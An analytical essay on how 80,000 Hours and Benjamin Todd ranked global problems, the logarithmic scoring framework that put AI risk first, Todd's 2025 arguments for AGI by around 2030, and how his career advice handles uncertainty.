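# Benjamin Todd's cause priorities before and after his 2025 focus on AGI

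## How 80,000 Hours ranked the world's problems before 2025

Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Much of its research has gone into cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems by how much good an extra person or dollar would do in each. In a series of essays in 2025, Todd argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive by 2030 and that working on it was probably the best thing a reader could do. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to AGI the same year. Todd's argument also refers to AI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI or a similar level of AI will arrive, and to an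 intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

80,000 Hours wrote in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that it had ranked risks from AI first since 2016.

Todd wrote only some of what 80,000 Hours published about the world's problems. Todd wrote the career guide, which covers the choice of problem and career capital (the skills, connections, credentials and savings that raise a person's later impact). Todd also wrote an early ranking, *A list of the most urgent global issues* (2014), and essays such as *The case for reducing existential risks* (2017). Other people wrote the "problem profiles", the long articles on single problems. Introducing the 2022 profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Benjamin Hilton said it mainly represented Hilton's own views, though the website director, Arden Koehler, had edited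 it.

The ranked list belongs to the organisation. Koehler explained in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that staff and outside advisers give their personal rankings in surveys, and Koehler then combines the answers into a list without a vote. Koehler acknowledged that this gives one person's views an outsized influence. Each new list starts from the previous one, so some of Todd's influence on the recent rankings comes through earlier lists, which his views and those of other early staff helped to shape.

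### From global health to AI

Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* begins in 2009 with global poverty. The philosopher Toby Ord showed Todd data in which the best health treatments in poor countries did about 10 times as much good per dollar as the mean and 60 times as much as the median. The world's poorest people also live on about a twentieth of the US poverty line, so money should go about 20 times as far among them. Todd multiplied that by a cautious factor of five for picking the best health programmes and arrived at a hundredfold advantage over typical social work in a rich country. The size of that gain suggested that switching to another problem might do even more good.

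Factory farming came next, because it affects vastly more individuals and receives far less money. The group then turned to future generations, after researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute introduced it to longtermism, the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority. Todd's example is that one generation a century for 100 million years makes a million generations, so a problem that affects all of them could matter far more than any problem confined to the present. This led the group to focus on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Engineered pandemics looked like a greater existential risk than climate change, and a more neglected one. AI followed in 2016, the year a program beat a top human player at Go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had expected that to take until about 2024.

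In *Which cause is most effective?*, its 2014 ranking, 80,000 Hours scored eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness". Research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism tied for first, each scoring 5, 4 and 5. Global catastrophic risks came third with 4, 2 and 5, and global health ranked lower with 2, 5 and 3. Global health had therefore lost its lead by 2014, and the ranking already included all the causes that Todd presents as successive discoveries.

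AI also rose more gradually than the 2016 date suggests. According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the 2026 edition of the guide chapter, 80,000 Hours first blogged about AI from a longtermist angle in 2013 and listed it among the catastrophic risks in 2014. *The four big challenges* (April 2015) included AI when the field had a handful of researchers and a couple of million dollars. A year later, 80,000 Hours announced a separate profile on AI in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016).

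The 2023 edition of Todd's guide, *The world's biggest problems*, dates 80,000 Hours' first writing on catastrophic pandemics to 2016, while the 2026 text dates it to 2014. The earlier date is right for a first mention. 80,000 Hours explains in a note that its 2014 list included biological risks among the most pressing catastrophic risks, and the third place it reports for that category matches the scored table. The 2016 date may refer to the first article on pandemics alone.

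The 2016 ranking covered ten areas, with AI risk first and health in poor countries last. 80,000 Hours rated extra work on AI risk as doing more than a thousand times as much good as extra work on health in poor countries. It put three areas in its "recommended" tier: AI risk, promoting effective altruism, and global priorities research, which is research into which problems most deserve resources. The rest were "sometimes recommended". Promoting effective altruism and global priorities research are indirect ways of helping with whatever turns out to matter most, so AI risk was already the only specific problem in the top tier.

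### The formula

The method behind these rankings came from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute and set it out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The aim is to estimate the good that one more person or dollar would do. Since nobody can estimate that directly for most problems, the framework splits it into three ratios:

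good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The first ratio is scale, or how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. The second is solvability, which is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would be expected to solve. The third is neglectedness, which is higher when fewer people and dollars already go to the problem. One more researcher expands a field of ten by 10%, but a field of a million by only 0.0001%.

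Because problems differ widely, 80,000 Hours scored each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors. For neglectedness, annual spending of $100 billion scores 0 points, $10 million scores 8, and $100,000 or less scores the maximum of 12.

80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until February 2017, when it announced the new definition in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017). The 2016 ranking therefore used a looser method.

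### What put AI risk first

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote the AI profile that applied the new rubrics, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017). The scores below come from the copy that the website American Security Today republished. Wiblin includes a spending figure for 2017, so the scores date from that year, not from the first ranking.

| Factor | Wiblin's estimate | Score |
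|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years | 15 of 16 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million of funding a year | 8 of 12 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% | 4 of 8 |
| Total | | 27 |

Under the scale rubric, removing a 1% risk of extinction scores 14 points and removing a 10% risk scores 16, so 15 points represents a risk of about 3%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the effort removes a hundredth of that risk, or 0.03 percentage points. If the field has about 100 people, each extra person contributes a hundredth of that reduction, which is 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million of averting the catastrophe. This agrees with the framework's conversion table, where 28 points correspond to 0.001%. 80,000 Hours advised against putting weight on such absolute figures and preferred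 to compare problems with one another.

Of the three inputs, only the spending figure is close to a measurement. Wiblin put global spending on AI safety at $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, with fewer than 100 people working directly on it. The risk estimate is a judgement. Wiblin had interviewed people in the field and cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, but only 29 of them answered, and the quoted result was about when powerful AI might arrive, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The 1% for solvability is even less well supported, since Wiblin conceded that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

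If the risk is at the bottom of the range and doubling the effort removes only 0.1% of it, the total drops from 27 to 24. 80,000 Hours treated a difference of 3 points or less between two problems as a close call and wanted 4 before it felt reasonably confident. Ordinary doubt about these two inputs could therefore erase a narrow lead over, for example, pandemics, but not a thousandfold lead over global health, which is worth 6 points.

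That larger lead depends on how the framework weighs different kinds of good against each other. In its scale rubric, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point scores the same 14 points as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or ending extreme poverty. Someone who thought that cut in extinction risk was worth a thousandth as much would rate AI risk and global health roughly equal. 80,000 Hours called these trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to values, and acknowledged taking a longtermist perspective in practice. The scores also implied that working on some problems was 10,000 times more effective than working on others, but the organisation thought the true differences were smaller, partly because a very high score might be a mistake.

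Informed readers could look at the same table and rank the problems differently. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, praised the overview in *Best problems to work on?* but ranked AI third among existential risks, after nuclear war and biotechnology. He added that AI might be first for research groups like the institute, which could do something about its neglect. People who shared most of the longtermist assumptions still disagreed about urgency, and I don't expect a better formula to settle that.

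### Is neglectedness a good guide?

Critics have objected to neglectedness more than to the other two factors, and part of the objection is algebraic. The percentage increase in resources is the denominator of solvability and the numerator of neglectedness, so it cancels out. A reader's comment on the 2017 announcement gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If the project has $1 million, doubling the money covers another 0.1% of the cost, which scores 2 points for solvability and 10 for neglectedness. If it has $10 million, doubling covers another 1%, which scores 4 and 8. The total is 12 both times, as it should be, because an extra dollar pays for a billionth of the drug in either case. In this example, knowing how neglected the project is doesn't help a donor decide where the next dollar would do the most good.

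The amount of resources a problem already has starts to matter when returns diminish, and the framework's defence depends on this. People take the best opportunities first, so later effort achieves less. 80,000 Hours thought returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. Under that assumption, a problem with ten times the resources is about ten times harder to make progress on.

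Todd offers evidence for this in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, the 2026 version of the guide's chapter on the framework. Expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. Todd also cites economists who found that new ideas are getting harder to find in fields such as crop research and semiconductors. This is decent evidence for big, established fields but much weaker for a new one, and Todd allows that returns can increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. AI safety was that small in 2017, so an extra researcher may have achieved less immediately than the formula implied, although building up the field would have been worth more. 80,000 Hours' partial answer was that early work on a new problem also shows whether the problem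 is tractable at all.

Work on some problems also brings no benefit until it is complete. An unfinished vaccine is useless, and the same may be true of an unfinished method for controlling advanced AI. The framework scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. This lets it score such problems, but does not show that the first researchers raise the odds of success more than the last ones do.

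80,000 Hours also accepted that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Research on the causes of ageing, for example, gets little money partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. For AI risk, the supposed bad reason was that society undervalues future generations. That longtermist premise also makes the scale so large, so a reader who rejects it has grounds to rate AI risk lower on both scale and neglectedness.

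Neglectedness is a useful hint about where to look, but treating it as a full multiplier depends on how returns diminish as funding grows, which nobody had measured for AI safety. The case for prioritising AI risk also rested on more than neglectedness. In a later version of the profile, 80,000 Hours put funding at around $100 million a year and the risk at about 10%, with solvability unchanged. On the 2017 rubrics, those inputs would score 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. The total of 26 would be only one point lower than before, even though funding had grown tenfold.

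### Why the scores went

80,000 Hours later stopped publishing numerical scores because, Koehler said, they seemed more precise than they were and the rough calculations behind them were not what drove the staff's views.

The second reason suggests that Wiblin's 27 summarised a judgement rather than produced it, and that the thousandfold gap of 2016 deserves less weight than its place in the ranking might imply. The organisation kept the three factors, and Koehler said that they still substantially drive its views.

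A reader of the 2017 profile who thought 1% was too generous for solvability could change it and see how the total changed, but the worded ratings that replaced the numbers do not allow this. In the forum post *seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader complained that some lower-ranked problems seemed to have ratings comparable to those of higher-ranked ones. For instance, AI was "somewhat neglected" and "moderately tractable", while nuclear security was "not very neglected" and "somewhat-to-moderately tractable", so readers had to guess the size of the gap. Koehler pointed readers to the profiles for the reasoning behind each placement, but 80,000 Hours has not published the surveys of staff and advisers that it also uses to adjust the order. When another forum user suggested building a new scoring model from the factors that did drive the views, Koehler was unsure it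 was worth the time of a two-person research staff and guessed that it would give the same false impression of precision.

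## Why Todd's 2025 essays put AGI first

80,000 Hours had already ranked AI risk first for nine years when Todd's essays appeared in spring 2025. The essays mainly gave an earlier date for AGI. The 80,000 Hours guide from 2023 had cited a 2022 survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, Todd gave roughly even odds that AI with transformative effects would arrive by 2030, though his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. By AGI he meant AI that matches people at almost all knowledge work, but he was most interested in forecasting AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, which might come sooner.

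### Four drivers of AI progress

Todd started by asking how long each input to AI systems could keep growing. The oldest driver is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text from the internet. The largest training runs had used over four times more computing power each year, and better algorithms had made that power about three times as effective each year. Together these give twelvefold yearly growth in "effective compute". By around 2028, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. That increase would equal the one from GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4.

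The next driver is reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it to favour reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023, GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, scored 70% in late 2024, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant field. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent about $1 million on computing power for this stage of training its R1 model, so Todd thought the largest companies could scale up this stage about a thousandfold.

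Models also improve when they think for longer. GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. Developers also build agents by adding "scaffolding", software that gives a model the memory and tools to carry out a long chain of steps. These agents depend heavily on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

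These four drivers had track records of very different lengths. Pretraining had more than a decade of data behind it, whereas o1 was about six months old when Todd wrote. He called agents the most uncertain of the four, partly because there were no great benchmarks for them.

### AGI by about 2030, or a slowdown

To project the drivers forward, Todd relied most on a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the task length at which models succeed half the time. That length was just under an hour for models like o1 and had doubled about every seven months. If the trend continued, it would reach a little over 100 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by the end of 2028. Since 2024 the doubling time had been closer to four months, a pace at which models would manage multi-week projects within two years. Todd therefore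 expected that by 2028 there could be agents with expert knowledge of every field that finish multi-week projects on their own.

He also argued that the inputs could not keep growing this fast for long. Companies could afford training runs of about $10 billion, but another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. The supply of researchers was also limited, and OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000. Todd expected growth to slow between 2028 and 2032. Either AI would be good enough by then to pay for and speed up its own development, or progress would slow and AGI would become less likely each year.

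How stark that choice is depends on the size of the slowdown, which Todd seems to have overstated. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. But at those rates, effective compute would still more than double each year, and the leap would take about seven years. In October 2026, Todd rewrote the essay as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, in which two years of progress would take five to seven years after the slowdown. He also added a middle scenario in which AGI arrives in the early 2030s. This addition seems right, because if AI were already close to AGI, a slowdown of this size would delay it by years rather than decades.

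### Three feedback loops

An early date would matter less if AGI were just another useful technology. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, a summary of the planned guide, Todd argued that AGI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade through three feedback loops. He discussed the feedback loops further in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

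**Algorithms.** AI that approaches human level at AI research would add the equivalent of 10 to 1,000 times the existing research workforce. Progress would then feed on itself if doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. Past data suggest a good chance that it would, but the true gain could be smaller. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and might fit ten. With efficiency tripling each year, three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million.

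In the hardware loop, companies spend their revenue from AI on chips, which run and train more AI. Todd thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger. Frontier companies' computing power had grown three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue had grown four- to fivefold. However, revenue would also grow faster than computing power if customers were catching up with what existing models could do, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

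**The economy.** An economy can't normally reinvest its output in more workers, but robots that do human work would remove that constraint. The research group Epoch AI found that in a standard growth model, general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 would make the economy grow by 30% a year. The economics is fairly conventional, and most of the doubt is about whether such robots will exist. Todd acknowledged that financial markets weren't pricing in faster growth and that economists remained sceptical.

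People who emphasise algorithms tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasise chips and robots expect an acceleration over 5 to 20 years. In the faster scenario, the main worry is sudden loss of control, and there is little time to respond.

The loops also lower the value of some other work. Todd advised delaying projects that people could do better with advanced AI in five to ten years. This makes sense for some long-term research, but much less for malaria prevention, because people at risk need protection now.

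### What the expert forecasts add

Todd (2025) reviewed five groups of forecasters in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*. The table gives the figures from spring 2025 and the weaknesses he listed in the article's current version, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Group | Forecast for AGI | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (2025) | Within 2 to 5 years | Incentive to hype; too optimistic in the past |
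| Published AI researchers (2023) | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform (2025) | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | Poor definition; forecasters unusually interested in AI |
| 33 superforecasters (2022) | 25% by about 2047 | Less knowledge of AI; predates ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a superforecasting team (2023) | About 28% by 2030 | Members selected for interest in AI |

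These groups were not all forecasting the same thing. The researchers estimated when AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people. Metaculus and the two superforecaster groups used a four-part definition that includes robotics but leaves out long projects and new scientific insights. The researchers also contradicted themselves, giving a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks by 2047 but only a 20% chance of it automating all occupations by 2079.

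Researchers' answers had moved less than the essays might suggest. The 2023 guide's figure of 2052 is only five years later than the newer survey's median of 2047. 80,000 Hours says the median fell by 13 years between the two surveys, which would put the earlier median at 2060, so the guide probably summarised the 2022 answers differently. Either way, researchers in general still expected AGI well after 2030.

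Todd concluded that experts could neither confirm nor rule out AGI before 2030. He compared this to 30% of experts thinking a plane will explode, in which case nobody should conclude that it is safe. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't support odds as high as 50%, which Todd based on his own reading of what drives AI progress. It also doesn't show that AI deserves more effort than other serious risks.

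### The case against

Todd thought the best argument against his view was that AI might become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones, because nobody can check the results quickly enough to train on them. Most knowledge work includes many messy tasks. If coding takes half of a software engineer's time, making it ten times faster only about doubles the engineer's output. Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing may be the hardest task to automate, and the algorithmic loop depends on it. If AI can't do it, revenue might not justify training runs above $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028.

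Todd replied mainly by citing METR's trend and pointing out that people can break long tasks into short ones. The trend is good evidence of progress, but mostly on software tasks with clear success criteria, and progress on those tasks is consistent with the objection. In the 2026 version, Todd adds that METR found similar rates of progress on its messier tasks. This strengthens his reply, but a similar rate from a much lower starting point could still leave AI short of AGI in 2030.

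Todd's other reasons for doubt included diminishing returns from pretraining, benchmarks that overstate progress, a war over Taiwan, and the possibility that innovation depends on learning by doing across the whole economy. 80,000 Hours (2025) also sent its newsletter readers a piece in June 2025 on reasons to expect a longer path to AGI, which said there was a good chance it would not arrive by 2030. Todd had supported his case with a study in which an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials, but he removed it after MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

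### The forecasts in late 2026

Benchmark progress has since been at the fast end of what Todd expected. By September 2026, frontier models could complete METR tasks that take humans over 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. Todd's essay put the figure at 30 minutes at the end of 2024. Doubling every four months from there gives about 19 hours, so the faster trend has roughly held. At an 80% success rate, however, models can complete only tasks of about three hours.

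In spring 2025, Todd guessed that AI would score between 50% and 100% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That August, he forecast only 32%. GPT-6 Astra saturated the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, so his later, more cautious forecast was less accurate.

Some evidence also supports the algorithmic loop, though much of it comes from surveys and models. Todd cites surveys in which Anthropic employees' estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the current gain for coders at AI companies at only about twofold. They estimate that if the trend continued, the gain would reach 20-fold in 2028, enough to speed up AI progress noticeably.

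The survey figures may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. It also noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Revenue growth has been less clear-cut. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that frontier AI revenue had grown 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. By the end of September he put the 2026 rate at 5.5-fold, still faster than in 2025. Revenue of about $100 billion a year also removes much of the earlier doubt about who would pay for a $10 billion training run. Wiblin reviewed the evidence of acceleration in 2026 and found it less decisive than it first appears, with models still struggling on complex real-world tasks.

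Other forecasters have not moved towards 2030. By February 2026, Metaculus's dates had moved two years later, to a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The same experts thought AI would probably reach 80% success on eight-hour METR tasks by 2030, but at the current doubling time it would do so in the first half of 2027. Either the experts expect a sharp slowdown or their forecasts are already out of date, and the second seems more likely for this benchmark.

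Todd now puts very rough odds of 40% on transformative AI within a few years, 30% on a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% on everything else. His confidence in the fast scenario hasn't risen since 2025, even though AI has exceeded many of his benchmark projections. But his 2026 definition of AGI is stricter, requiring AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

### How the list changed

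In the 2025 primer, Todd put loss of control first among the biggest and most neglected problems, followed by concentration of power and new kinds of bioweapon. Next came the ethics of digital minds, the use of AI to make better decisions, and the risk that people gradually lose influence as automated systems take over. The governance of other effects of explosive growth and the worsening of existing dangers, such as great power conflict, came last. 80,000 Hours had long treated pandemics and better decision-making as separate areas, but here they appear as consequences of AI or uses for it. Someone who accepts the feedback loops has good reason to group them this way, because faster science could bring new weapons sooner, but the grouping would obscure the independent case for each problem for anyone who doubts the loops.

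The 2026 book restores some of that independence. In it, 80,000 Hours names three "nearly tied" top problems: loss of control of advanced AI systems, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. The case for prioritizing pandemics rests largely on cheaper bioengineering and would still hold if AGI were long delayed. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower. The book also suggests that the right person might do even more good by pioneering work on an emerging issue, such as the moral status of digital minds.

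### Rescoring AI risk

AI safety is far less neglected than it was. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 alignment researchers in the 2023 guide and about 1,000 people in alignment and control in the 2026 book. On the old logarithmic scale, that increase lowers its neglectedness score by about one point in three years.

80,000 Hours no longer publishes scores, so this comparison with Wiblin's 2017 score is unofficial. It uses the 10% risk from a worked example in the book. Todd also writes there that 10,000 people could plausibly lower the risk by one percentage point, which is a tenth of the total. Growing the field from 1,000 people to 10,000 takes a little over three doublings, so each doubling would remove about 3% of the risk.

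| Factor | 2017 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 3% risk | 10% risk | +1 |
| Solvability | Doubling removes 1% | Doubling removes about 3% | +1 |
| Neglectedness, by people | About 100 | About 1,000 | −2 |
| Neglectedness, by money | $10 million | Up to $1 billion | −4 |

One more person working on AI risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million, the same as in 2017, because the changes since then cancel out. When measured by money, though, the total score falls from 27 to 25, so an extra dollar does about a tenth as much good. The two measures differ because spending per person has grown, although the $1 billion spending figure is an upper estimate. These figures give no reason to think that AI risk has become a better target under the old formula since 2017.

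The extra point for solvability is the least well supported. A higher score is reasonable because there are now many more concrete projects, such as research into how models work internally and methods for monitoring them. But the increase of one percentage point is Todd's guess, and he accepts that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health.

Less crowded problems within AI might score better. Only tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power, so it could score around three points higher than alignment on neglectedness. But there may be less for a new person to do in such a small field, so a lower solvability score could offset some of that advantage.

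Shorter timelines barely affect the score. The scale rubric counts risk over a whole century, so moving the same catastrophe from 2050 to 2030 changes nothing unless the total risk also rises, perhaps because there is less time to prepare. The essays add urgency, which has no separate term in the formula. If half the risk comes from scenarios in which AGI arrives by 2030, work that only takes effect after 2030 misses that half and is worth about half as much as equally effective work that takes effect sooner. That is a good reason to work on AI now rather than later, but a factor of two is small next to the differences 80,000 Hours sees between problems.

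Todd estimates in the book that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times more impactful than work on global health, whereas the 2016 ranking implied a difference of more than 1,000 times. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the methods differ. The 2016 figure adds up scores under a longtermist weighting. The newer one starts from AI risk receiving about 1% of the resources that global health does, then adjusts by judgement for AI risk's existential scale, its lower tractability and the tendency of extreme estimates to be wrong. Counting only people alive today, and assuming his 10,000 people succeed, Todd calculates that each would save 8,000 lives, perhaps 20 times what someone could save by donating to global health over a career. Any larger multiple therefore depends largely on how much weight a reader gives to future generations.

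## How Todd's career advice deals with uncertainty

When 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first, it warned readers of its guide that its views on the biggest problems had changed a great deal and could easily change again. Someone who chose a career from the ranking might therefore spend years training for a problem that later moved down the list. Todd's guides suggested work that would be useful whichever problem ranked highest, and told people starting their careers to gain transferable skills.

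### "Going meta"

80,000 Hours used the phrase "going meta" for work one step removed from the problems. Global priorities research is the most direct example, because people who don't know which problem matters most can help find out. The guide suggested jobs at Coefficient Giving, the Global Priorities Institute and Rethink Priorities, or in economics departments and think tanks. The book edition (80,000 Hours, 2017) described Owen, who left pure mathematics to become the first employee of the Global Priorities Project, which advised policymakers on which global problems were most pressing. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours listed this research as a "priority path" alongside AI policy, AI safety research and operations management.

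Broad interventions improve the institutions that deal with many problems at once. A better US government would help with climate change, pandemics and AI, but a huge number of people already try to influence it. In the guide, 80,000 Hours preferred more neglected projects, such as giving decision-makers better forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, had found that some teams and methods predict geopolitical events far better than others. Even so, broad interventions were among the areas 80,000 Hours was most uncertain about.

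People could also save money or build career capital, and decide how to use it once they knew more. According to the guide, it could be even better to invest in a community of people who want to do good. Its example is Giving What We Can, whose members donate 10% of their income to the charities they think are most cost-effective. Every $1 spent on growing the group had led to over $9 in donations to its top recommended charities. If eight-ninths of that money would have reached those charities anyway, the spending would still have broken even. But the ratio is for past spending, and the next dollar might bring in less.

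Members give to whichever charities look best at the time, so they can move their money when the evidence changes. This is a strong argument for donations, which are very easy to redirect, but a weaker one for careers. A malaria researcher who becomes convinced that AI matters more may need years to retrain. The guide also admitted that people who do meta work find it harder to tell whether their efforts are working.

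### From transferable skills to specialist ones

In *Should you wait to make a difference?* (80,000 Hours, 2014), Todd advised people to concentrate on career capital early. After that, the balance between building career capital and making a difference depended on how urgent their chosen problem was. He advised anyone still very unsure which problem to work on to learn transferable skills such as marketing and management. Todd also thought early help was especially valuable in new areas with room to grow quickly, because the best work might be gone later. AI safety was such an area by 2016, so his reasoning already gave some support to entering it early.

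80,000 Hours argued more strongly for flexibility in its 2017 guide. It contrasted management, which almost every organisation needs, with expertise in Kenyan microfinance. Because new problems would emerge and some old ones would shrink, it thought keeping the option to switch problems was probably worth a slight loss of short-term impact. 80,000 Hours recommended that especially uncertain people work in the technology sector, management consulting or professional services, or at a small, fast-growing company with a good boss, though it thought people with a clearer goal could probably find something better than consulting.

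Many readers seem to have missed that last condition. The December 2017 entry in 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes engaged readers aiming for consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship. 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best start for someone focused on its top problems, and blamed its guide for emphasizing flexibility too much. It now wanted most people to enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. But it took another year to add a note to the old chapter, partly because Todd didn't have time to finish the articles that would have replaced it.

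The advice had therefore narrowed more than seven years before Todd's essays on AGI. *The career and the community* (2019) objected to the new emphasis on specific skills, arguing that people often become influential through career capital more broadly. This seems right for government, where seniority and connections matter a lot, but it is less convincing for technical research, where a newcomer with the right skills can contribute quickly.

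80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, the current version of the chapter, describes one such newcomer, Daniel Ziegler, who could code and wanted to do AI safety research. He asked Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, how to enter the field. Ziegler spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers and practising the main algorithms with a housemate, then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Todd now describes prestigious jobs such as consulting and law as often "an expensive form of procrastination". He advises people who don't know where they want to end up to look for the place where they would learn fastest, even if it isn't prestigious.

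### Todd's own change of work

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd explained how he had made this choice himself. Around 2016, after the founding of OpenAI and a computer's victory at Go, 80,000 Hours told its readers it was a good time to work on AI. Todd decided to keep building effective altruism instead, because it suited his skills better, it would bring in more people, and he was still very uncertain about AI. If another problem turned out to matter more, the community could switch to it.

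As AI timelines shortened, Todd came to think the case for working directly on AI was getting stronger, and he has worked on it directly for the last few years. This follows fairly naturally from his original reasons, since an option to switch is worth less to someone who is already fairly sure which problem to choose, and new recruits need time to become useful. The argument about numbers still applies, because someone who persuades three capable people to work on AI may achieve more than by working on it alone. Much of what Todd has published about AI, including his advice on how to enter the field, is meant to persuade people to work on it.

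Todd said he almost wished he had followed the 2016 advice more closely, because people who did are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. But those are the people who stayed and did well, so their success is weak evidence of how the average person who moved into AI in 2016 fared, or of whether Todd would have done more good by doing the same.

### The 2025 advice

In March 2025, Todd published 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a summary of his planned AGI guide. In April he published an essay called *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* The summary's advice depends on experience. It recommends that people with some work experience, roughly those aged 25 and over, spend 20 to 200 hours (half a week to five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. If nobody hires them, they should ask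 people in the field how best to spend the next 3 to 12 months.

Todd advises people under 24 to usually put more weight on career capital and people over 30 to put more on using the skills they have, while those in between could do either. He says beginners can still try for an entry-level job or fellowship, but most will need one to three years to learn a useful skill, such as machine learning engineering, security or policy. He chose these skills partly because he expected them to keep people employable through the next wave of automation.

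Todd also advises everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI arrives much later or not at all. In a 2026 interview with SuperDataScience, he described a plan with three parts: a best guess, some nearby alternatives, and a fallback if everything goes wrong.

Todd's 2025 advice leaves a lot of flexibility about jobs, skills and timing, but much less about which problem to work on. In 2017, the main reason for flexibility was that another problem might turn out to matter more. In 2025, Todd mostly recommended it as protection against failing to get a job or being wrong about when AGI will arrive. Several of the old meta strategies also reappear, now aimed at the AI transition. Todd wanted more strategic research, better forecasting, community building and donors. Someone who works on AI strategy can change their mind about which AI risk matters most, but would find it harder to switch to working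 on factory farming.

Todd advises anyone who is undecided to try working in AI for five years. He thinks this most likely won't set them back, because AI will be important even without AGI and they can probably return to their previous path. That is plausible for a software engineer or a civil servant, but much less so for an academic close to tenure or a doctor halfway through specialist training. Todd gives no figures on how many people have gone back successfully. Many AI safety jobs are also at nonprofits, and the 2017 guide warned that moving from a nonprofit to a business is harder than the reverse.

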